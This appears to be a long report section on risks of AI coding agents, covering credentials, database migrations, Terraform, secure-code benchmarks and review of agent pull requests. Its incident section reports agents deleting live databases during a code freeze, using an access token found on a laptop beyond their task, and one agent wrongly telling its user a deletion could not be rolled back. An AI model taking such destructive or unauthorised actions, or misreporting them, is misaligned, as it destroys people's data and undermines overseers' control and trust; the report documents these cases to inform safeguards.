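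The stolen-account campaigns matter for AI agents because an agent that pushes code needs a credential, and anyone who steals it can do whatever the agent is allowed to do. None of the analyses reports whether the automated accounts in wfx-loot belonged to AI agents. But a team that wants its agent's low-risk changes to merge without review may give the agent's account the same kind of exemption from branch protection. The exemption would cover any change from that account, so a thief with the agent's token could merge malicious code. It is safer to keep branch protection in place for the account and have a separate system approve only the kinds of change the team has decided are low-risk.

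## Database migrations and infrastructure changes

An AI-written migration can delete customer orders, and an AI-written infrastructure file can delete the whole database that holds them. A team can replace a stolen publishing token, but it can recover deleted orders only from a copy.

### What a migration does

A migration normally runs once on each database, whereas application code runs every time a customer uses it. If a new version of the code fails, the team can restore the old one. A migration tool keeps a list of the scripts it has applied and runs any new ones in order. It logs in under an account with unusual privileges. In PostgreSQL, for example, only a table's owner can alter it, according to the *ALTER TABLE* documentation, and an owner can also delete the table.

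Reverting a pull request that contains a migration removes the migration file from the codebase but doesn't change the database. Many teams also write a reverse migration, which restores the structure of the tables but not deleted data. PostgreSQL can group most changes into a transaction and undo them all if one fails, but it can't undo them this way after the transaction commits.

### Adding, rewriting and dropping a column

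Suppose the shop's PostgreSQL orders table has 10 million rows and takes up 20 gigabytes, and the agent's migration adds an empty column for delivery notes. PostgreSQL records the new column in its catalogue without rewriting the existing rows, so it locks the whole table only briefly. CYBERTEC, a PostgreSQL consultancy, measured about 3 milliseconds for adding a column with a fixed default value.

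If a migration adds a column whose default PostgreSQL has to calculate separately for each row, such as a random tracking code, PostgreSQL rewrites the whole table and its indexes. A migration with a fixed default avoids the rewrite, though the two may differ by only a few characters. In older versions any default caused a rewrite, and the blogger brandur recalls that new operators often locked their tables by accident because they couldn't see the extra work from the command.

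Most changes to a column's type also require PostgreSQL to rewrite the table. If the agent converts prices from decimals to whole numbers, even simple reads have to wait until the rewrite finishes, so the shop can't show or take orders. The rewrite may temporarily need another 20 gigabytes of disk space.

Dropping a column is fast however large the table is, because PostgreSQL only hides the column. The command can't start until queries already reading the table have finished, as CYBERTEC points out, and new queries queue behind it. The old values remain on disk for a while, but ordinary commands can no longer reach them.

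| Change to the orders table | Lock on the table | Data lost | What a reverse migration recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an empty column | Milliseconds | None | The old structure, but it deletes any notes customers have written since |
| Convert prices to whole numbers | Until the rewrite ends | The cents | Decimal prices, without the original cents |
| Drop a column | Brief, after a possible wait | Everything in the column | An empty column |

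Tests are poor at catching these problems because a CI job usually runs migrations on a small database of made-up records. Rewriting a table there takes no noticeable time, and deleting a column loses no data that anyone needs.

### Infrastructure as code

Infrastructure-as-code files describe the servers, networks, databases and access rights that a company wants. A tool such as Terraform compares the files with its state file, a record of what it already manages, and produces a plan of what to create, change or destroy. It makes those changes when someone applies the plan. If somebody deletes the lines that describe a database, Terraform plans to destroy the database. Restoring the lines after that plan has been applied creates a new, empty database. Some settings can't be changed in place, so the tool destroys the old resource and creates a replacement. A replacement database also starts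 out empty.

These files can also open a network path or widen someone's permissions, which destroys nothing and may go unnoticed for months.

Agents now write many infrastructure changes. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) studied 349,156 infrastructure pull requests on GitHub. The number with signs of an agent rose from fewer than 100 a month before May 2025 to 8,057 in May 2026. These pull requests were also about four times as long as those written by people, which makes it easier for a reviewer to miss a dangerous line.

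An AI model labelled what each change did, and people checked samples of the labels. Of the agents' pull requests submitted through a developer's or bot's account, 14.2% broadened permissions, compared with 9.8% of people's pull requests, but the uncertainty was too large to establish a difference. Agents' changes seemed less likely than people's to destroy a resource that holds data (at most 4.5%, against 8.5%), but this comparison is weak because the sample used to test the labels contained only three destructive changes.

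The kind of change may predict risk better than whether a person or an AI agent wrote it. About a quarter of the agents' pull requests that removed resources, or moved them to another platform or tool, might have destroyed stored data. This figure is tentative, and it is based on the proposed changes, not on what happened when somebody applied them.

### Cases of damage to live systems

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out the coding agent of Replit, an online development platform. Fortune (2025) reported that during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change, the agent deleted live records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the deletion back, but he recovered the data himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent working in development had reached the production database,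 so the freeze evidently hadn't removed its access.

Amazon's case is more disputed. The Financial Times reported that in mid-December 2025, a tool for tracking spending on AWS, Amazon's cloud division, went down for customers for 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". The engineers would normally have needed a second person's approval, but in this case they didn't.

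Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role that gave the engineer more access than intended. It said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had enquired about it. It also said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Amazon called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event happened elsewhere in Amazon.

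In its rebuttal, Amazon disputes the cause and scale of the December incident but not the reported deletion. The excess permission made the deletion possible but doesn't explain why the agent chose to delete, so both explanations can be right. Neither account gives the exact commands. Kiro may have applied an infrastructure file or called Amazon's services directly, but in either case nobody else had reviewed the change.

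*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* gives the fullest account of such a loss. In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the teaching site DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code and Terraform to set up another website. To save perhaps $5–10 a month, he added it to the course platform's Terraform setup, against the agent's advice. He had also left the state file on his old laptop when he changed computers, so Terraform found no record of the existing systems and began creating duplicates.

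Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the agent and asked it to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file across. The agent unpacked it, replaced the current one with it and then used Terraform to destroy everything listed in it, which now meant the live course platform. This deleted two and a half years of coursework and the automatic backups.

People make the mistake of leaving a Terraform state file on one machine about as often as AI agents do. Barrak and colleagues compared 2,645 matched pairs of pull requests and found that 7.7% of agents' pull requests and 7.6% of people's introduced a Terraform setup without shared storage for its state.

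In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent was working on a problem in staging, a test copy of the live system. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for the hosting company Railway, the agent found an access token on the user's computer and used it to delete a storage volume. The token gave access to the customer's entire account. Railway's website would have delayed the deletion by 48 hours, but the interface the agent used carried it out immediately. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the backups were on the same volume. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the outage at 30 hours.

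The case closest to a migration is from July 2026. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, relays a developer's Reddit post about a personal website. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database. The agent ran a migration tool that compares versions of a database's structure by clearing a disposable copy and replaying the project's migrations in it. But the agent had given the tool the live database's address, so it reset all 22 tables. Two disappeared altogether because the migration files were out of date and didn't include them.

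### Reviewed files and direct commands

| Case | How the damage happened | Reviewed file or direct command | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Agent changed the live database | Direct command | Lemkin restored the data |
| Kiro, December 2025 | Agent reportedly deleted an environment | Exact method not public; no second person's approval | Service returned after a reported 13 hours |
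| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Agent ran Terraform's destroy operation | Direct command | AWS restored a hidden backup after 24 hours |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Agent called the hosting company's interface | Direct command | Railway recovered the data |
| Personal website, July 2026 | Agent ran a migration tool on the wrong database | Direct command | Most of the data, from backups and other sources |

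None of these losses came from a reviewed file. A requirement that a database specialist approve every migration file would not have applied, because the agents acted directly on the live systems. Reading the outdated migrations on the personal website would not have revealed where the agent was about to run them.

However, the cases don't show that reviewed migrations are safe. An agent that deletes a company's database in seconds makes the news, but a merged migration that locks a table for ten minutes looks like an ordinary outage, and the company may never disclose whether a person or an AI wrote it.

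Even when an agent runs a destructive command directly, the company may not record an incident. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes developers who had turned off per-command approval because the interruptions slowed their agents down. Two of the agents deleted tables in production. The tables were temporary and the developers meant to rebuild them, so the company recorded no security incident, although the same access could have deleted real data.

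*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 2,208 versions of 69 operational tasks, such as deleting an old branch or rolling back a release. The versions varied in how clearly they named the target, and the agents ran in sealed containers with approvals turned off. In runs where the agent acted, it did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time when the instruction named the exact target, but only 8.6% of the time when the target was vaguest.

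Agents acted about as often when the stakes were higher, in 64.0% of runs on a shared or production system and 65.5% on a contained one. Agents exceeded the task's scope most often on infrastructure and monitoring tasks (77.2% of runs), compared with 14.4% for tasks such as closing old issues. These results don't predict how often agents cause damage at work, because the infrastructure group was small, the study used small or older models (including Claude Haiku 4.5), and its instructions were deliberately vague. But they suggest that teams shouldn't rely on agents to be more careful on live systems.

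### Missing evidence on AI-written migrations

No published study appears to measure how often AI-written migrations lose data or lock tables, or to compare them with human-written migrations. Barrak and colleagues use "migrate" to mean moving infrastructure to another platform or tool. Soualhi and Suleiman measured how long mixed application and infrastructure changes took to merge.

The closest evidence comes from work on moving data between different kinds of database. In *AptMQL-Bench* (2026), agents design a new structure for the data and write scripts to copy it across. An agent may miss some columns of a wide table or omit a whole table it judges obsolete. A second script therefore checks the result, and a human reviewer repeats the process with the agent until every original table is accounted for. The original data still exists during this process, unlike when a migration drops a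 column in place.

*When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) reports a small test in which language models wrote commands for a database whose schema didn't include all of its rules. In several cases, the models left unfinished placeholders in the commands without any warning, and running them would have silently corrupted the data. The paper recommends putting such rules in the database itself, so that it enforces them no matter who writes the command. This protects against invalid data, but a migration with enough permissions can still remove the rules.

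*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that evidence on how often agents damage production systems in general is also sparse, but argues that a team with an exposed production system shouldn't wait for better figures.

### Controls

The evidence for the following controls comes mostly from what went wrong in these incidents, since nobody has published a trial of how much data loss the controls prevent.

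Separate credentials address the cause that most of the cases share. If the agent can reach only a development database, it has to write a migration file to change live data, and a CI job with its own account applies that file after the merge. A reviewer can then read a change that the agent might otherwise have run unseen. Replit began separating development and production databases automatically after Lemkin's loss. The PocketOS case shows that one forgotten token on a laptop can defeat this separation. A team can also give the agent a PostgreSQL account that doesn't own the tables and so can't drop them, though it may still be able to delete their rows.

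A dry run shows what a change would do before it is applied. For infrastructure, this is Terraform's plan, and Grigorev noticed the duplicates in one. But a plan is only as accurate as the state file, and he didn't check a plan before the final deletion. For a migration, a team can run the script on a recent full-size copy of the database and measure how long it locks each table. The copy has to be separate from the live database, and the agent working on the personal website failed to keep them separate.

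Teams can also split a risky migration into stages. DB Pro, which sells database software, describes the usual pattern for replacing a column. The team adds the new column, has the program write to both columns, copies the old values across, switches reads to the new column and then drops the old one. Until that last step, the team can go back without losing data. The process takes several releases, and someone has to remember to complete the migration.

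Backups help only if the agent can't delete them. Grigorev now keeps copies outside Terraform's control, and each night an automatic job restores one and checks that it works. He also turned on deletion protection, though he notes that somebody with enough access can turn it off. Railway extended its 48-hour delay to every deletion, including those that agents request. Even a good backup lacks any changes made after it. If the shop backs up its database at 2 a.m. and loses the database at 11 p.m., it loses 21 hours of orders unless it also keeps a continuous log of changes.

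A named approver can catch a deletion that is technically valid but unintended. Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access after the Kiro incident, and Grigorev now reads every plan and runs the commands himself. But people who get frequent approval requests may start approving them out of habit, without reading them closely. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, though many of those requests are probably harmless. An approver is likely to be more useful when reviewing only the few changes that delete or rewrite live data, with both the file and the dry run's output to read.

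## Production code

Production code keeps running for as long as the service is up, unlike a migration. In the shop, it includes the code that displays delivery notes, checks logins and calculates payments. It runs under the service's account, which can read the customer database and use the payment provider's key. Much of its input comes from strangers, since anyone can type into a form on the shop's website.

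An attacker can therefore exploit an honest mistake in this code without getting anything malicious into the project. In July 2026, attackers began exploiting a flaw in WordPress, a widely used program for running websites, soon after the flaw was announced. SANS (2026), a security training organisation, reported that the flaw could let someone without an account run commands on the server, but did not link it to AI.

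Any harm from production code usually comes later than harm from a build script, which can steal a credential on its first run. Tests may run production code before review, but the code gets the live service's credentials and input from strangers only after deployment, so a reviewer can still catch a flaw before anyone exploits it.

### Staged release and rollback

A team can also limit the harm after the merge with a canary release. The team sends a small share of traffic to the new version and compares its errors and response times with those of the old one. If the new version does worse, the team withdraws it before most customers have used it. According to Google's *Canarying Releases*, this requires a way to deploy to part of the service, a way to judge the result, and a release process that uses that judgement.

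AWS's *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation* recommends automatic rollback. A team can also put a new feature behind a feature flag, a setting that turns it on or off. For example, if a shop's new delivery notes feature causes trouble, the shop can switch it off without rolling back the rest of the program.

Some faults take time to appear. Graphite quotes Amazon's guidance that a typical release waits at least an hour after each single-server stage, at least 12 hours after the first group of regions, and two to four hours or more after each later group. Amazon may also wait for a minimum number of requests, such as 100 uses of a particular function, because an hour without errors is little evidence that code works if nobody has used it.

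At the food-delivery kitchen company CloudKitchens, more than 80% of service releases go through a canary. In *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, Dauginis and Chen recommend canaries as a safeguard when AI writes more of the code, though they had not yet seen code quality fall.

Canaries work best for faults that many customers trigger quickly and that show up in the measurements. They can miss a login flaw that causes no errors until an attacker finds it months later.

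### Three changes with the same rights

A single tier for production code would give equal review to changes that run in the same service with the same rights, even when mistakes in them would likely have very different results. For example, an agent might reword a button, edit the login check and change how an online shop calculates a customer's total.

| Change | Likely result of a mistake | How the team finds out | What rollback leaves unrepaired |
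|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded button | Confusing text | Somebody reads it | Almost nothing |
| Login check | Strangers can enter customers' accounts | Perhaps only after an attack | Data that strangers have already seen |
| Payment calculation | Customers pay the wrong amount | Complaints, or accounts that don't balance | Payments already taken |

An access check can look correct and still rely on the wrong information. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, a list of published vulnerabilities traced to AI-written code, includes one in the AI agent OpenClaw. OpenClaw was supposed to accept messages only from approved senders, but it accepted a matching display name in place of a fixed ID, and senders can change their display names. Tests with only honest senders would have missed the flaw.

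A pricing mistake at Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending service, caused damage that a rollback could not repair. In February 2026, the service valued a token worth about $2,200 at just over $1. People and automated traders rushed to exploit the error. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* reports that borrowers lost 1,096 of the tokens and that Moonwell was left with $1.8 million in bad debt. A Moonwell developer had submitted the faulty code change with Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author.

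Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that a security auditor first blamed Claude for the error, then said that even senior developers could have made it. Three months earlier, Moonwell had mispriced a different asset and been left with almost $3.7 million in bad debt. Its pricing code evidently warranted careful review, whoever wrote it.

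The three changes differ less in risk when an attacker controls the agent, because a malicious line in the file that draws the button can use the same credentials as one in the payment code. A team can more safely put wording changes in a low tier if the wording is kept in a separate text file that the program never executes.

### Veracode's results by type of flaw

Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools, regularly tests how often language models write insecure code. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks in Java, JavaScript, C# and Python. In each task, a model completes a function that could be written securely or insecurely, based on a comment describing what the function should do. Veracode's scanner then checks the code for one of four types of flaw, with 20 tasks for each type.

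The table compares the spring pass rates with those in Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), published in July.

| Type of flaw | What an attacker could do | Secure, spring | Secure, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Change a database command by typing part of one into a form | 82% | 83% |
| Weak cryptography | Break the protection on stored or transmitted data | 86% | 87% |
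| Cross-site scripting | Run a script in another user's browser | 15% | 15% |
| Log injection | Add false entries to the service's logs | 13% | 12% |

The delivery notes could have a cross-site scripting flaw. If the program displays a note without sanitizing it, a script in the note could run in the browser of the employee who reads it. Veracode explains that a model can prevent SQL injection by applying a familiar safe pattern in one place, while preventing cross-site scripting requires following the text through the program. A model given only one function may be unable to determine whether another function sanitizes the text.

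The average across all types was 56% in the July report, up from 55% in the first report a year earlier. The four rates in the table average only 49%, so the two averages probably cover different sets of models. *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (Underhill, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest of the 11 newly tested models, at 68%, followed by GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.8. Results also varied by language, with 63% of Python tasks secure but only 30% of Java tasks.

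These figures are for models working without the help developers normally give them. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) states that the tests used no agents, extra tools or human review, and that the instructions didn't mention security.

### Coding agents on real vulnerabilities

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested complete agents, which could read a project, build it and write their own tests. The researchers started from 150 vulnerabilities, mostly in public projects. For each one, they removed the vulnerable function, the whole file or a larger part of the program, and had agents rewrite it from a description with no mention of security. This gave 450 tasks in seven languages. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether a known attack still succeeded.

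The code worked in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, depending on the model. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that both worked and resisted the attack, at 25.1%. The other five models (GPT-5.6-Sol, GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3) scored between 16.4% and 24.7%.

In one task, Kimi-K3 rewrote a file import feature, expanded its own tests from 27 checks to 33, and fixed a bug. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests because it used a standard function that lets an uploaded file create arbitrary objects inside the program. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the safe version of that function.

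The agents did best on memory errors, such as writing past the end of a reserved space, producing working, secure code in 34.3% of attempts. The rate was 18.3% for access control, which covers who may do what, and 0.7% for information exposure, where a program returns data it should withhold. Wu and colleagues point out that a bounds check is part of writing code well, while the description did not include the rule about which data to withhold.

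Wu and colleagues took every task from a place where the original code had a vulnerability, and they deliberately favoured complex cases, so their result does not mean that three-quarters of all agents' code is vulnerable. Some models also reproduced the original code from memory, including the flaw, which is less likely to happen in a company's private project.

Existing code in a project also affects how secure an agent's new code is. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave five agents the same task in two versions of a real C or C++ project, one where similar code elsewhere in the project was secure and one where it was insecure. Across 20 pairs, the share of secure results was on average 35.4 percentage points lower in the insecure version. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. The newest models tested, Claude Opus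 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, also copied flaws.

The effect was much smaller when agents wrote a separate web application that didn't depend on the existing ones. Insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share of results that were both correct and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with having no neighbours. An agent's record in one part of a codebase may therefore be a poor guide to its work in another. If the shop's older pages display customers' text unsafely, the agent may well write the delivery-note page the same way.

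### Security pull requests written by AI

Benchmarks don't measure which code reviewers accept. For *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) started with 33,596 AI-written pull requests created before August 2025 in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 675 related to security, such as fixes for vulnerabilities. They ran the scanner Semgrep on each project before and after the change and counted new alerts.

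The scanner found at least one new weakness in 104 of the pull requests (15.4%) and raised 853 alerts in total. The most common type, at 36.2% of alerts, was an inefficient regular expression, a text-search pattern that certain input can make extremely slow. An attacker could use one to tie up a server. The next most common types were command injection (13.0%) and path traversal (10.3%), which lets a user reach files outside the intended folder.

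A few pull requests account for much of this ranking. Only 15 of Copilot's rejected pull requests had any alerts, but they contained 289 of the 306 alerts about regular expressions and 92 of the 110 about command injection. By contrast, at least 57 of the 87 alerts about path traversal were in merged pull requests.

Projects merged 354 of the 675 pull requests and closed 219 without merging, while 102 were still open. About 14% of the merged ones had a new alert, compared with 13% of the rejected ones, so reviewers were about as likely to reject a change that the scanner flagged as one it didn't. They may have been right to merge some of the flagged changes, because a scanner also flags code that nobody can exploit.

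The reasons for rejection were mostly unrelated to security. Maintainers gave no explanation for 38.8% of the rejected pull requests, and another 12.3% were closed after inactivity. Bugs or incompatibility with existing code accounted for 10.5%, poor design for 5.9%, and missing or failed tests for 4.1%. Maintainers cited distrust of AI-written code in 1.8%. None of the study's 14 categories was specifically for new security flaws, though the bug category may include some.

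Rabbi and colleagues didn't include human-written security fixes for comparison, so their study can't show whether people introduce fewer weaknesses. They also didn't separate production code from tests and scripts, where the same alert may matter less.

### Whether newer models and automatic checks narrow the gap

Actual projects will probably do better than these tests suggest. A scanner found every failure in Veracode's results, so a team that runs a similar scanner before merging would get a warning. Agents also identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases when Sun and colleagues asked them to review vulnerable code they had just written. The review covered only vulnerable code, so the result doesn't show how many false alarms the agents would raise about sound code.

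Reminding models about security also helps. When Wu and colleagues added a sentence to each task asking for secure code, the share of working, secure results rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6-Sol, and by about 16 points for Qwen3.8-Max and 17 for GLM-5.3, with little change in how often the code worked. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1.1 points. Even with the reminder, every model's code was still insecure on most tasks.

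Using a second model as a reviewer may catch more flaws, because different models made different mistakes. At least one of the six models produced working, secure code in 44% of Wu and colleagues' tasks, against 25.1% for the best model alone. But reaching 44% would require choosing the right answer every time, and a reviewing model might not recognise it.

It is harder to show that newer models are safer by themselves. In Veracode's tests, models that reason before answering averaged 56%, compared with 51% for others. But GPT-5 models with extended reasoning scored 70–72% in October 2025, slightly above the best of the models added in July 2026.

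Public records of flaws don't settle the question either. Georgia Tech's list contained 78 vulnerabilities by late March 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the monthly count rose from 6 in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, but the rise may only reflect agents writing more code. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, told The Register that the count was a lower bound because many projects remove the signs of AI authorship, and he estimated the real number at five to ten times higher (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*).

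*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that human bug fixes followed AI-written changes less often than chance would predict. This is probably because developers give agents a disproportionate share of bug-fixing and maintenance work, so the finding doesn't show that agents write safer code on equivalent tasks.

Automatic checks are also least effective against the flaws that agents are worst at preventing. A scanner can detect a database command built from a customer's text, but it can't flag code that shows the shop's customers each other's delivery notes unless somebody has written down a rule against it. Even with the reminder, agents almost never prevented information exposure in Wu and colleagues' tasks. The reminder was general, so the experiment doesn't show how much it would have helped to specify exactly which data to withhold.

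## How AI-written changes are reviewed in open repositories

Scanners and tests miss some of the worst flaws in AI-written code, so pull request reviewers have to catch them. Public GitHub projects show who commented on a change, who approved it and how soon it merged, and researchers have used these records to study how people review agents' work. In mid-2025, reviewers looked harder at changes to privileged files, such as workflows, only some of the time. Review of agents' work has become more common since then, but the newer studies cover privileged files much less.

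### Matching mixed changes with ordinary ones

The most detailed comparison comes from Soualhi and Suleiman, who studied 26,999 pull requests from June and July 2025, all merged by the end of August. They combined two existing datasets, both limited to projects with more than 100 stars. AIDev supplied 21,855 pull requests, all from six AI agents, and MOSAIC-3M supplied 2,570 from five of the same agents and 2,574 from people.

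A program sorted the changed files by path. The infrastructure category covered workflows, container files (which describe the environment a program runs in), infrastructure-as-code files and scripts in folders such as "tools". A pull request counted as mixed if it changed at least one application file and one infrastructure file. The shop's delivery-notes change would count as mixed because it edits both the program and the workflow, but a change to only the program and its tests would not.

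About 4.5% of the agents' pull requests in each dataset were mixed, and more than 70% of these touched CI files.

Mixed changes tend to be larger than others, and larger changes usually take longer to review. To allow for this, Soualhi and Suleiman paired each mixed change with an application-only change by the same agent. The two had to match in kind of location (such as frontend or backend code), programming language family, and whether they included tests. Among the changes that met these criteria, they chose the one with the closest number of application files. About a third of the mixed changes had no close match, mainly because they were too large. This left 687 pairs in AIDev and 80 in MOSAIC-3M, plus 79 pairs of human-written changes matched in the same way.

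### How many changes merged silently

A silent merge is one with no comment or review from any person other than the author. Soualhi and Suleiman removed automated messages before counting, about two-thirds of all comments. In the table, "reviewed" means someone other than the author submitted a formal review on GitHub. A few changes received comments but no formal review, so the rows don't add up to 100%.

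| Authors and dataset | Type of change | Reviewed | Merged silently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, AIDev | Application only | 47.5% | 47.2% |
| Agents, AIDev | Mixed | 53.1% | 43.1% |
| Agents, MOSAIC-3M | Application only | 52.5% | 42.5% |
| Agents, MOSAIC-3M | Mixed | 36.2% | 56.2% |
| People, MOSAIC-3M | Application only | 72.2% | 21.5% |
| People, MOSAIC-3M | Mixed | 73.4% | 19.0% |

In AIDev, reviewers looked at agents' changes that mixed application and infrastructure files slightly more often than at application-only ones. In MOSAIC-3M, they looked at the mixed changes less often. People's changes got about the same amount of review either way, so there is no sign of extra care with infrastructure files there either. The more consistent difference is that agents' changes got less review than people's, whatever files they touched.

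The silent merges of mixed changes were also fast, taking a median of 26 minutes in AIDev and 31 minutes in MOSAIC-3M. Changes that somebody reviewed took a median of about 50 hours in AIDev and about 16 hours in MOSAIC-3M.

In AIDev, changes that mixed application and infrastructure edits took a median of 16.6 hours to merge, compared with 3.5 hours for application-only changes. But the median difference within pairs was less than an hour, so much of the gap comes from a minority of very slow cases. Edits to CI files had the largest effect, multiplying the time to merge by about 3.8. MOSAIC-3M showed no clear delay. A long wait is weak evidence of close reading, since a pull request may wait two days before anyone opens it.

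### Outside contributors and the odds of review

A project's owner who asks an agent for a change may merge it without involving anyone else, as many owners do with their own code. To exclude such cases, Soualhi and Suleiman looked separately at 2,232 pull requests in MOSAIC-3M from contributors with no formal role in the project. Other people reviewed 82.7% of the human-written pull requests and 63.6% of the agent-written ones.

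The study reports this as an odds ratio of 0.363, or a 63.7% reduction in the odds of review. Odds compare how often something happens with how often it doesn't. Out of 1,000 human-written changes, 827 got a review and 173 did not, so the odds were about 4.8 to 1. Out of 1,000 agent-written changes, 636 got a review and 364 did not, so the odds were about 1.7 to 1. Dividing the agents' odds by the human odds gives 0.37. The published figure differs slightly because it adjusts for the size of the change, whether it included tests, and the project's popularity.

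The chance of review fell by 19 percentage points, or a little under a quarter. This is a 63.7% reduction in the odds of review, not in the number of reviews. The share of changes without a review roughly doubled, from 17% to 36%. These figures cover all changes by outside contributors, not specifically workflows or other infrastructure.

The study may have counted some agents' changes as outside contributions when they were really maintainers' own work. Copilot opens pull requests from its own account, which may have no formal role in a project even when a maintainer requested the change.

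The gap may also depend on which projects researchers compare. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), who unlike Soualhi and Suleiman included pull requests that never merged, found no recorded review on 61.4% of 33,596 agent pull requests in AIDev (*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*). But when they compared agents and people within the same set of projects, at least one person had helped review 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human-written ones.

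About 26% of the human comments on agents' pull requests in those projects gave instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing check, rather than evaluating the code. On human-written pull requests, the share was 1.6%. Among pull requests that had any review, people alone reviewed 8% of the agents' and 25% of the human-written ones. AI tools did some or all of the reviewing on the rest.

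### Did infrastructure edits change the amount of review?

Soualhi and Suleiman call their work a causal study, meaning that they attribute the difference within pairs to the added infrastructure file. The matching rules out several other explanations, such as the choice of agent and the number of application files, but not differences in purpose, because the datasets lacked reliable labels for whether a change fixed a bug or added a feature. Purpose could matter because a maintainer might merge an urgent workflow repair immediately but leave a new feature for later.

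The results from MOSAIC-3M are also fragile. The published rates imply 45 silent merges among the 80 mixed changes and 34 among their partners, a difference of 11 pull requests. The statistical test uses only the 27 pairs in which exactly one change merged silently, and in 19 of those it was the mixed change. If infrastructure edits made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time (p = 0.052), just above the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AIDev result is statistically stronger (p = 0.015) and is in the opposite direction.

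The two datasets also contain different mixes of agents. Soualhi and Suleiman dropped 5,004 of Claude Code's pull requests from AIDev, about 94.5% of its total, because their file lists were missing. Claude Code accounts for 52 of the 979 mixed changes left in AIDev, compared with 55 of the 117 in MOSAIC-3M. Reviewers may have treated its changes differently from those of Copilot and Codex, which dominate the AIDev sample. The disagreement between the datasets could therefore partly reflect differences in agents and their users rather than infrastructure.

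Both datasets contain only merged pull requests. If reviewers rejected many risky infrastructure edits, that work is missing from the figures.

A maintainer may have read a change even if it was merged without comment. Half an hour is long enough to check a short change, and team members may also discuss it in a private chat. But many changes were merged with no record that anyone else checked them, which matters if a team later needs to find out who approved a workflow and why.

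### How edits to CI files fare

An earlier study, *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026), used the October 2025 version of AIDev to examine CI edits, whether or not they came with application code. Its detailed counts show that CI files were about 1.1% of all the files agents changed. The paper's summary gives 3.25%, but that is the share for all files in YAML, a text format used for many kinds of configuration. A third of those were CI files.

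Counting pull requests better shows how often reviewers see such edits. About 7% of the agents' pull requests changed a CI file, which is close to the rate for people in a 2025 study by Watanabe, Li and colleagues. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* compared Claude Code's pull requests with others by the same developers in the same projects. In samples of merged pull requests, 6.1% of Claude Code's and 7.2% of the developers' own involved CI changes.

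Ghaleb found that 67.77% of agents' pull requests with CI edits were merged, compared with 71.80% of those without. CI runs succeeded at almost the same rate in both groups, at 75.59% and 74.87% respectively. These totals combine agents whose results differ widely, including Cognition's Devin.

| Agent | Merged, with CI edit | Merged, without | Runs passed, with CI edit | Runs passed, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
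| Codex | 77.0% | 82.9% | 64.0% | 64.1% |
| Devin | 63.4% | 52.5% | 83.2% | 81.3% |
| Claude Code | 61.0% | 58.9% | 78.4% | 72.4% |
| Cursor | 60.0% | 65.7% | 83.1% | 79.1% |
| Copilot | 58.7% | 40.9% | 74.8% | 68.8% |

The lower overall merge rate for CI edits doesn't establish that reviewers were stricter about them. The overall rate for other changes is high largely because Codex, whose pull requests usually merge, wrote most of them. Copilot's and Devin's pull requests were much more likely to merge when they included a CI edit. Merge rates also don't show whether reviewers checked a change carefully or merged it without review. Ghammam and Almukhtar likewise found that developers usually merged agents' build files quickly and with little comment.

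Ghaleb concludes that agents' CI changes are as reliable as their other code and that most may not need extra scrutiny. That conclusion relies on passing runs, which are poor evidence that a CI change is reliable.

### Passing checks that the change has edited

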